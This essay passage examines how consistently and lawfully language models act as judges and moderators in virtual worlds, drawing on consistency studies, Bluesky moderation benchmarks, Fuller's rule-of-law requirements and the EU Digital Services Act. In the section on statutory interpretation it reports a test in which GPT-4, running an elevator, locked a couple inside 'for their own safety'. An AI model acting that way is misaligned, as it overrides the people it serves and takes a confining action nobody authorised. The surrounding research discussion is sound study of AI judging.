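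| How the model leans | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 70 to 30 | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 55 to 45 | 49.5% | 48% | 46% |

Voting works well when the model leans strongly towards one verdict, but barely helps when it is almost evenly split. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some idea of how common each case is. Two small OpenAI models chose the better of two good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, but for each model the figure was 6% or less on at least half the tasks and above 20% on 28% of them. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, which may account for some of the reversals. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

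A cheaper option is to use repeated runs to find the close cases and send them to a person. If a model rules one way 70% of the time and the other way 30%, five runs will be split about 83% of the time. An operator that sent every split decision to a human moderator would catch most of these cases, while clear ones would usually go through without review.

Voting can also make rulings worse. If the model gives the correct ruling only 30% of the time, as it could in the 70/30 case, a majority vote of five reduces the chance of a correct ruling to 16%. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that the value of consistency depends partly on how well the judge's verdicts match the right answers.

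Different models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of five does not supply five independent opinions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on 84 grading decisions that a specialised decision model had got confidently wrong. The language models repeated the wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the mistakes had been unrelated.

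### Why a fixed seed doesn't help much

When a model picks words at random, it uses numbers that the computer generates from a starting value called the random seed. If the operator fixes the seed, the same text should produce the same ruling. Re-running the 70/30 case would then give the same answer every time, and the inconsistency would seem to disappear.

Even with a fixed seed, the model still leans 70 to 30. About three in ten seeds would have produced the opposite ruling, and nobody had a reason to prefer this one. If an appeal consists of running the case again with the same seed, it will always fail, and the repeated answer will look like confirmation.

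The fixed seed may not even ensure that two residents are treated equally, because their cases rarely have identical text. Different names and incident times slightly shift the model's probabilities. If the model writes out its reasons before it rules, one different word near the start can lead to a different ruling. Storing the seed is still worthwhile, because it may let an investigator reproduce a disputed ruling. To find out how close the case was, she would have to rerun it with many other seeds.

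Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying with the same harmful request. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 23.6% at temperature 1 and 5.1% at temperature 0. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, however, a judge that becomes steadier from run to run can also become more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

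In an invented example, a model rules against a resident 60% of the time when the report uses one wording, and 40% of the time when another resident's report uses a different wording. If verdicts are sampled at random, the two residents get different rulings 52% of the time. If the operator makes the model always give its likelier verdict, each resident gets the same ruling on every run, but the two residents' rulings always differ from each other.

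### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, has asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means. In the case before him, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, and the contractor's insurance covered only landscaping. Newsom reasoned that models trained on so much everyday writing might reflect how people use such words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the idea on 138 insurance disputes and 15 models.

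The models judged each dispute under nine wordings of the question. One version ended "yes or no?" and another "no or yes?". Others asked whether the policyholder was not covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was covered, or which of two options was right, in both orders. In only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a dispute and a model did the model give the same judgment under every wording.

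That figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. Some wordings could confuse anyone, such as asking whether they disagree with the statement that John is not covered, and the four most troublesome wordings produced 67% of the minority answers. Even without those four, the other five agreed only 33% of the time. Many of the 15 models were also small or had no training in following instructions, and some gave the same answer to nearly every dispute. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same judgment in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 disputes, or about half, and it has since been superseded.

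Purushothama and colleagues worry about "prompt shopping", where someone with an interest in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. In a virtual world, the operator writes the question that accompanies every case. If the operator uses one template for everybody, the wording doesn't create differences between residents, but it can bias all the rulings in one direction without changing the published rules. For the largest Llama model without instruction training, the share of "covered" judgments moved by 44 percentage points when the statement it had to agree with changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered".

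Residents word their own reports and appeals, and confident wording may help them as it did in the Call of Cthulhu tests. An operator could check whether rulings depend on the template or the wording by rerunning a sample of old cases with several templates and several neutral retellings, and counting the rulings that change.

### Thirty-five equally good moderators

A retrained model may rule differently even when nobody meant to change anything. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same small language model 40 times to recognise toxic statements. They used the same examples each time and varied only the random seed, which sets some of the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as an existing public model.

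At least two of the 35 copies disagreed on 34.2% of the test statements, but two copies picked at random disagreed on only 8.3%. The first figure is larger because one differing copy is enough to make a statement count as disputed, and it would tend to grow if the researchers trained more copies. The second is closer to what an operator would see after retraining its classifier once.

Gomez and colleagues liken the 34% to court cases in which the judge flips a coin. But on the disputed statements, an average of about 86% of the copies agreed with one another, which is more than coin flips would produce. The analogy is also imperfect because a company deploys one copy, which would normally give the same answer to everyone who posts the same sentence. Chance enters earlier, in which copy the company happened to train.

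Their stronger finding is that the copies also disagreed about statements on which human annotators had been unanimous, so some of the conflict came from the models and not from the difficulty of the case. The rate of disagreement also varied by type of statement, at about 35% for anti-LGBTQ statements and 30% for misogynistic or misandrist ones.

These 2024 experiments used a type of model that is now old, and statements that researchers had chosen partly because they were hard to classify. The risk still applies to any operator that retrains its model often, as Valve did with VACnet. A resident might find that a phrase she has used for months is suddenly a violation, although nobody changed the policy.

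Large modern models can agree very closely on some tasks. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, graded other models' answers to magistrate-level legal tasks. The four resulting rankings of those models had a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical. But each ranking was based on average scores over many answers, and averages hide disagreements about single answers. The result is therefore little evidence that two models would rule the same way on one resident's case.

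### Bluesky's policy in four versions

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to the policy text using ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The set has four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, unmoderated posts that closely resembled the moderated ones, and posts by organisations such as universities and news outlets. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

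They then tried two ways of telling a model the policy. In the first, the model read written instructions, which included short definitions of labels such as "rude" or "threat" and, optionally, Bluesky's community guidelines, detailed rules about what each label covers, or both. In the second, the model read the definitions and a set of posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Majumdar and colleagues compare the first method to civil law, which works from written codes, and the second to common law, which works from earlier decisions.

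They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with the full written policy scored 0.60, the best result, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Working backwards from the published rates gives approximate counts, with about 24 real violations among the random posts scored:

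| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Bluesky's system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 29 | 3 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 3 |
| Wrong flags | 13 | 0 |
| Violations missed | 8 | 21 |

Gemini is better at finding violations, but nearly half of its accusations are wrong, while Bluesky's system made no false accusations in this sample. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a resident facing a ban would care more about precision. The sample is also small, so a few posts either way would change the scores noticeably.

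Past examples did about as well as instructions, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemini, a difference of about one wrong flag. The result depended on which examples were used, and typical violations of each kind worked best. When the researchers instead chose the past posts most similar to the one under review, the share of harmless random posts wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% to 28.7% across the models tested, possibly because many of the similar posts were violations that Bluesky had moderated. Using examples also took longer than using instructions, about 6.5 times as long for Google's open model Gemma 4.

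The detail of the instructions mattered more. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, because models given only the definitions were too strict. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had to reconstruct much of this detail from documentation by the company that supplies Bluesky's image classifier.

Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gave 95% and 96% of the random posts the same status, flagged or not flagged, however much of the policy they received. These figures are weak evidence of consistency, because nearly all random posts are harmless and a model that never flagged anything would score 100%. Rulings on the remaining 4% to 5%, or 40 to 50 posts, changed with the length of the policy, and these posts outnumbered the real violations.

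Switching models under the same policy also changed the results. With the full instructions, GPT-5.6 flagged about 45 of the random posts, 14 of them correctly. Gemini correctly flagged more than 14, with fewer flags overall.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the rules behind their decisions on the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Of the 177 rules in the full policy, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. This doesn't prove that the models ignored half the policy, because they chose their quotations only after deciding, and some of the unused rules, such as those on copyright, were unlikely to apply to the labels in this sample.

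The two models mostly cited the same rules when they agreed on a label, but cited different rules when they disagreed. For some posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen cited an exception to it, such as the one for crude language that isn't aimed at anybody. Two lawyers might disagree in the same way. The citations would be useful in an appeal because a reviewer could see which exception was in dispute.

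### How consistent are people?

People also disagree about these posts. The two researchers who labelled ModerationBench had practised on 100 posts and written a shared guide, but they still initially disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts, more than they eventually judged unsafe. Over the whole set they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.813 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When two of the researchers judged whether Gemma or Qwen was right in cases where the models disagreed, kappa fell to 0.27.

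Professional judges are not very consistent either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared pairs of similar cases and found that most judges decided both the same way between 60% and 80% of the time. When the two cases had gone to different judges, agreement was only slightly better than chance. These figures probably understate judges' consistency, because cases that look alike in a dataset can differ in ways that justify different outcomes. Such differences cannot explain the models' reversals in the experiments above, where the text was identical.

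The 500 legal questions allow a rougher comparison between models and judges on the same disputes. Each question had split three judges two to one, so two judges picked at random from a panel would disagree two-thirds of the time. The three models disagreed with each other on 21% to 30% of rulings. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose the cases because the judges had disagreed, which exaggerates the human figure. Even so, it would be unfair to reject an AI judge merely for ruling inconsistently on questions like these.

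More agreement among graders isn't always an improvement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. The examiners and models all agreed where the regulations prescribed how to grade. Where the regulations left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgment, two examiners read the task one way and the third another, and the study treats both readings as coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the range of the first two examiners, and none reproduced the third's reading. A candidate who depended on that reading would have had one chance in three with a human examiner and none with any of the models.

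## Consistent rules or just outcomes: what the rule of law asks of an AI judge

An administrator could give every resident the same ruling on the same facts and still treat them all unfairly, for example by enforcing a rule it had never published. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller used the story of a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways to explain what rules need before people can live by them.

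### King Rex's eight mistakes

Rex comes to the throne eager for reform and begins by repealing all existing law. He finds that he is no good at formulating general rules, so he decides each dispute as it arises, and his subjects can see no pattern in the results. Next he writes a code but keeps it secret. When they object, he offers to settle each year's disputes at the start of the following year, with the benefit of hindsight, but people need to know the rules before they act. He finally publishes a code that is impossible to understand. Experts clarify it and reveal that it contradicts itself. The next version is consistent but demands the impossible, for instance by making it a crime to sneeze or faint in the king's presence. Rex drops these demands but amends the code so often that nobody can keep up. When he finally stops amending it, he judges cases himself, and his verdicts bear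 no relation to the code.

Each failure corresponds to something that law has to be. An administrator that is a model can fail in all eight ways too:

1. General. A model that an operator asks only whether an act was fair, without giving it a rule, decides case by case as Rex first did.
2. Public. If the line between banter and harassment exists only in a classifier's weights (its parameters), the operator has published the word "harassment" but not the rule. Publishing the weights wouldn't help residents, who can't read a rule from them.
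3. Prospective. An operator that runs a new classifier over last year's chat logs and bans people for what it finds is punishing them under a standard that didn't exist when they typed.
4. Clear. A rule can be clear to residents and mean something else to the model. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes research by a student named Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that they don't currently interpret texts as people do.
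5. Free of contradiction. A role-playing world might require players to stay in character and also forbid threats, which puts anyone playing a pirate in a difficult position. A model can rule on her case by favouring one rule without mentioning the conflict.
6. Possible to obey. The paralysed man who played ARC Raiders with his mouth couldn't give up the software for his controller and still play.
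7. Stable. An operator that silently updates its model changes the law without notice.
8. Applied as announced. The Call of Cthulhu models sometimes skipped dice rolls that a clear rule required. A model that reverses itself when it gets the same text twice can't be applying the announced rule correctly both times.

Fuller held that a total failure on any one of these requirements leaves people with no legal system, rather than a bad one. Partial failures are normal, and the requirements can conflict. For example, when an operator corrects a model that misreads a rule, its rulings move closer to the published text, but the law that residents have been living under also changes. Announcing the correction in advance would satisfy both requirements better than making it silently.

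The standard objection to Fuller came from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out that a government can meet all eight requirements and still be very wicked. A game could have a clear, stable, published rule that bars newcomers from owning land, and its model could enforce the rule perfectly, but that wouldn't make the rule just. Fuller's requirements still help residents a lot, because people can plan around a bad rule they know about and campaign against it.

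At the end of Fuller's story, Rex dies and his successor, Rex II, hands the government to psychiatrists and public relations experts, who are to make people happy without rules. Yampolskiy's personal universes, in which a superintelligence adjusts each world to its resident's values, closely resemble Rex II's plan.

### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Several experiments bear on Fuller's last requirement because they compare how closely models and people follow a rule when something else pulls them away from it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Across the appeal's four versions, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court had either followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question, or departed from it.

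Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students had responded in the same way. The judges gave weight to sympathy and little to precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, and none worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who follows the legal rule and disregards everything else.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used GPT-5 and a more routine question. Two earlier researchers, Klerman and Spamann, had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. As *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, the experiment varied three things:

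- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived.
- The more sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant.
- The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska.

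Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Judge | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Guessing between two states would give about 50%, so the judges as a group did hardly better than chance. Going by the table, an administrator updated from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 under the same written law would have gone from following the law half the time to always following it. Residents would have had reason to welcome the change, but also to want notice of it.

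The judges' score probably understates their ability. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as the original study did, but in a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site, they warn that departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness". A standard like South Dakota's gives judges discretion, so a judge can legitimately reach a different answer. One commenter added that judges usually leave technical questions like this one to their clerks. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage if the original experiment was in its training data.

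Discretion doesn't fully explain the judges' answers either. They followed Wyoming's firm rule more often than South Dakota's standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also didn't favour the sympathetic party in this experiment, so it's hard to argue that they were departing from the law out of compassion. Some probably made mistakes. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner acknowledged that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors.

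### When departing from a rule is a merit

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 should replace the judges. They write in *Judge AI*, in a passage quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Norton (2025), that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally or socially bad result. They also reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than experienced human judges, because it decided much as students did and experienced judges are presumably better than students.

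That inference holds only if experience taught the judges when to set a rule aside. Experience may also have taught them that nobody will stop them. Sympathy is also an unreliable guide to justice. A moderator who lets off a charming player and bans an awkward one for the same insult departs from the rule, but only the charming player benefits. To show that departures are a merit, an experiment would have to separate good reasons for leniency, such as an emergency, from irrelevant ones, such as charm.

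*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments using short written cases that set legal rules against justice. The experiments compared about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Human participants balanced the rule against the fairness of the result, while the models mostly applied one or the other. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

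Requiring the models to give reasons had little effect, although the same requirement did affect people. Telling the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. Precedents also had little effect, which is surprising given how strongly precedent affected GPT-4o in the war crimes case. This may be because precedent was the main legal argument in the war crimes appeal, while a model already told to follow a clear rule may have little need for earlier cases.

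In a virtual world, this would give the operator's instructions a great deal of power, because one sentence in a prompt that no resident sees could decide whether the model judges everyone by the rules or by what seems fair. Suppose a game suspends anyone who leaves a ranked match, and a player leaves because her fire alarm goes off. A model instructed to apply the rules will probably suspend her. A model instructed to be fair will probably excuse her, but it may also excuse a player who made his teammates lose by leaving because he was having a bad evening.

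Katz and Zamir also found much less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports the same for sentencing, where GPT, Gemini and Claude differed less on two fictional cases than 123 retired judges did. These results are compatible with the reversals in the experiments on repeated questions, because those questions came from appeals that had divided the real judges, while a clear rule leaves a model less room to vary. Katz and Zamir consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks.

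### Rewriting rules until the readers agree

Part of the problem is that the rules themselves can be ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a person or let one come to harm. A passenger had told the model about a virus outbreak and a government order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. Both decisions are possible readings of the same law.

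Luxi He and colleagues propose two remedies that legal systems already use. Legislatures and agencies rewrite vague laws, and courts follow canons, traditional guidelines for reading legal texts. To test both, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution, the list of principles Anthropic used to train the model. They then asked five open models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

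For the rewriting experiment, they had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each conversation 12 times, each time with instructions to read the rule in a different way. One reading kept narrowly to the words, another served the rule's broad purpose, and the other ten followed more specific canons. Their measure of disagreement is entropy:

disagreement = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the 12 readings that reach verdict v, and the formula adds up the terms for every verdict. If the verdict is yes or no, disagreement is 0 when all 12 readings agree, 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split six to six.

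The simpler of their two methods then works like this:

1. Collect conversations on which the readings split badly, with a disagreement of at least 0.9. With 12 yes-or-no readings, that means at least four dissenters.
2. Show a smaller model the rule and three of these conversations, and have it write ten new versions of the rule.
3. Judge a separate set of disputed conversations under each version, and keep the version with the least disagreement.
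4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement falls below 0.01.

The other method trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement and for staying close to the original wording. He and colleagues tried both on the five rules that had divided the readings most. They measured the results on 5,000 conversations that neither method had used, and selected revisions that most of seven human reviewers thought had kept the meaning:

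| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
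| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Average disagreement fell by about 87%, a large effect for such small edits, but much of the improvement could come from conversations irrelevant to the rules. Three of the revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to refrain from something. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture. A reply about baking bread might violate a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture if the rule is read narrowly, but not if it is read broadly. The same reply plainly doesn't promote torture, so it obeys the revised rule on any reading. Disagreement could therefore fall without the rule becoming any clearer about difficult requests, such as one for an interrogation scene in a novel. Measuring disagreement only on conversations that involve cruelty would test this.

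He and colleagues acknowledge that the method improves agreement but does not guarantee that the new rule matches what its makers intended. The 12 readers were one model in different roles, so they may have agreed more easily than separate models or people would.

The other remedy leaves the rule unchanged and restricts how judges may interpret it. The researchers gave all five models the same interpretive instruction, such as to follow the rule's literal wording, and tested this on the five rules that had divided the models most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no such instruction. The benefit varied by rule. Many instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about wanting solely to benefit humanity.

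Restricting the permitted readings of a rule doesn't always reduce disagreement. If ten readings favour a resident and two go against her, an operator that allows only one of each turns a clear majority into a tie. An operator would have to test any instruction that restricts readings on its own rules. It should also publish the instruction, since the instruction can determine the outcome of a case just as the rule can.

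### "No unsporting conduct"

Suppose a game's operator is reviewing its ban on "unsporting conduct". Courts can strike down laws this vague, as the US Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" gatherings. The operator asks 12 readers, either models or people, to rule on four cases, then changes the rule to "Players must not taunt a defeated opponent or leave a match before it ends." The votes in this example are invented.

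| Case | Votes to punish, old rule | Votes to punish, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing on a defeated opponent | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Hiding until time runs out while ahead | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Leaving the match because of a fire alarm | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Trapping a teammate in a doorway all match | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The revision reduces average disagreement from 0.79 to 0, and players benefit a lot. A cautious player now knows that she may hide when she's ahead, and anyone who receives a penalty can see which part of the text she is supposed to have broken. The model also has less room to enforce its own idea of sportsmanship.

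But two of the four rulings have become worse. The player with the fire alarm is now penalized, though most readers would have spared her, and the one who trapped his teammate goes unpunished. Both changes improve the score because it is based on how much the readers agree, whether or not they agree on the right answer.

The operator could fix these cases by adding an exception for emergencies and a ban on obstructing teammates. Players would then find something else the list doesn't cover. This is why the law keeps some vague standards, such as what a "reasonable person" would do. Models may be able to apply such standards fairly well. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots came close to human judgments of reasonableness, though the researchers also saw worrying trends.

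A better design might keep both kinds of rule but give them different consequences. Breaking a rule on the specific list could lead to a suspension. Under the general ban on unsporting conduct, a moderator could only stop what the player is doing and warn him. The operator would then add the new offence to the list. The first player to trap a teammate would get only a warning, but nobody would lose an account under a rule they couldn't have understood beforehand.

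### A responsible person or a reliable one

Scholars and lawyers disagree about whether a model would qualify as a judge if it applied good rules more reliably than people do. Supporters of AI judges argue that automated judging can be objective in a way that biased and fallible people can't, and cheap enough to offer to everyone. One of them, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, has given Claude entire case files and asked it to write the court's opinion.

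Some supporters also have a product to sell. In *We Built Judge.ai*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote Arbitrus, an AI arbitrator they helped build. They claim it already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. A company's claims about its own judge need independent testing, but a lower price would matter to residents like the Call of Duty player b00lin, who had to go to court to get his ban lifted.

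Another argument, from principle, is that residents agreed to published rules, not to a moderator's private sense of fairness. If a rule leads to bad results, its makers should change it for everyone, because mercy in individual cases tends to go to people who are persuasive or well connected. Fuller offers some support for this, describing an implied bargain in which people obey the announced rules and the government judges them only by those rules.

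In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that a convincing opinion is not enough. In their view, people accept a judge's opinion because the judge has worked from the legal sources to a conclusion, and a language model can produce the same kind of text without doing that work. They say a model would have to pass two tests. Its answers must be reliable, so that a small change to the prompt doesn't reverse them, and they must measure what they are meant to measure.

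In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment. A model may approximate how ordinary people use the word "unsporting", but somebody still has to decide what the game should forbid, and common usage has no democratic authority to settle that. The objection about democratic authority is weaker in a virtual world, where the operator was rarely elected either. Still, the operator can be named and criticised for its choice, which it might otherwise present as a fact about language.

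Even when a model is reliable, the question of who is responsible for a wrong decision remains open. The title of Pasquale's *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) sums up the case for human responsibility, and some judges share the concern. After a district judge told a newspaper that he had used AI in his work on an election case, an appeals court responded by quoting a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

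Posner noted in his lecture that human judges belong to institutions with appeals, colleagues and public pressure, and that these would be hard to recreate for a machine. Even when a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People can question a human judge about a close decision, criticise her for it and watch whether she decides the next one differently. If a model decided, they would have to do this with whoever chose and instructed it.

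Adding a person's signature doesn't necessarily supply that responsibility. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* reports that the American Arbitration Association has launched a service whose chief technology officer says the idea is to "let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates its output. If the reviewer has little time and approves almost everything, residents can blame the reviewer, but no person will have made the decision. The same article reports that courts in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely drafted by AI.

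Another of Posner's objections arguably counts in favour of AI. He says that models learn the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges publish, and miss the motives and pressures behind real decisions. But residents can read only the official story before they act. A human moderator whose published reasons differ from his real ones fails Fuller's eighth requirement, and a model that actually followed the published reasons would be an improvement.

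For most rulings in a virtual world, such as whether a player left a match early, residents probably most need the rules to be applied reliably, and no operator could pay a person to consider every case carefully. A permanent ban under a vague rule is different, because someone has to decide what the rule should mean and defend that choice. The two kinds of ruling are hard to tell apart, since a player who left when a fire alarm went off looks like a routine case to a model applying the rule against leaving early.

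## What the law already requires: the EU Digital Services Act

European Union law already requires many online services to explain their rulings and to involve a person when someone contests one. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, covers companies that carry or store what other people write, say or upload. It applies wherever the company is based, as long as people in the EU can use the service. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force.

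The Act helps residents with three of the four things they need from an accountable administrator: learning the rule, learning the reason for a ruling and contesting the ruling. It doesn't give them the fourth, the power to change or remove the administrator.

### A mute for harassment

Suppose a large game platform with public text chat mutes a resident for seven days because a classifier scored one of her messages as harassment. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) sets out what the company owes her:

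1. Published terms (Article 14). Before any ruling, the terms must describe the limits on what residents may post and the tools that enforce them, including algorithms and human review. If the service is mainly for children, children must be able to understand the limits. The company must also enforce them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for her freedom of expression.
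2. A statement of reasons (Article 17). When the mute starts, the company must tell her how long it lasts, what facts it relied on, whether software found the message or helped decide the case, which term the message broke and why, and how to contest the decision.
3. An internal complaint (Article 20). She has at least six months to complain, free of charge. The company must give a reasoned answer and decide under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means".
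4. Outside dispute settlement (Article 21). She can take the case to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for a nominal fee at most. If she wins, the company pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the company nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. She can also go to court at any stage.
5. A public report (Article 15). At least once a year, the company must publish how many restrictions it imposed, how it detected the violations, how many complaints it received and how many decisions it reversed. For automated tools, it must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

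The classifier can still mute her without human involvement, because the Act requires staff involvement only after she complains. Even then, "supervision" could mean one employee overseeing a model that drafts hundreds of answers. Embark's promise that a person reviews every ban appeal is stronger.

The outside body is of little use against a seven-day mute, because it has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex dispute. Someone who has permanently lost an account has more to gain. The body's decisions don't bind the company, but the company must report how often it carries out such decisions.

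Article 14 has another gap. A company must tell residents about significant changes to its terms, but it can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without changing the terms. The duty to enforce diligently may help, since a company would struggle to defend a penalty based on a single flag from a classifier it knew was usually wrong.

Article 17 is stricter than many game companies' usual practice. It requires notice by the time a restriction starts, so a platform generally can't shadow-ban a resident by hiding her posts without telling her. The requirement doesn't cover bulk commercial spam or users whose contact details the platform doesn't have.

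Read literally, the article covers even a single masked chat message, since it applies to "any restrictions of the visibility of specific items of information". On Roblox, players see a row of hash marks where the filter removed something, but not which rule it applied or how to appeal. The filter masks so many messages that a full statement of reasons for each would overwhelm players with notices. A short label naming the rule, with a link to an appeal, would be more useful to them, though it might not satisfy a regulator.

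### A ban for cheating

If the platform permanently bans another resident because a model judged her aim to be superhuman, she loses more than the first resident did, but the Act may protect her less. Article 17 covers an account suspension only when the company imposes it because "information provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks the terms. Articles 14 and 20 contain similar wording, and Article 21 covers the same decisions as Article 20. A harassing message is plainly information that a resident provided, but using an aimbot is conduct in a match and may not qualify.

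The ban could still arguably be included, because the Act doesn't define "information" and a player's aim and button presses reach the server as data from her computer. But the Act defines hosting as storing information at the user's request, and players don't ask a company to keep that data.

Article 20 offers better support because it requires a company to reverse its decision if a complaint shows that the complainant's "conduct does not warrant the measure taken". This suggests that the drafters had more than messages in mind. However, "conduct" may refer to repeatedly posting illegal material, for which Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users. The right to complain still depends on a decision about information.

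Some legal commentary passes over the difficulty. Esports Legal News (2025) leaves out the condition about information, summarising Article 17 as applying whenever a platform takes an action that affects a user's content or account. It discusses bans for cheating and for toxic behavior together. Chambers' *Time to riot*, a legal guide to consumer protection in gaming, says games count as hosting services or online platforms only if they store or spread content made by users. This concerns which companies the Act covers, not which bans, but it fits a narrow reading better. *What is the EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page from the mobile games company Huuuge Games, also fits that reading better, because it describes the right of appeal as a right to contest penalties "for reported content".

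The narrow reading seems closer to the Act's words, though a court could decide otherwise. If it is right, a player banned for an insult gets reasons, a review by staff and a cheap way to take the dispute to an outside body, while a player banned for an aimbot she never used may get none of these. The second player needs them more, because she doesn't know what the software detected, whereas the first at least knows what she typed.

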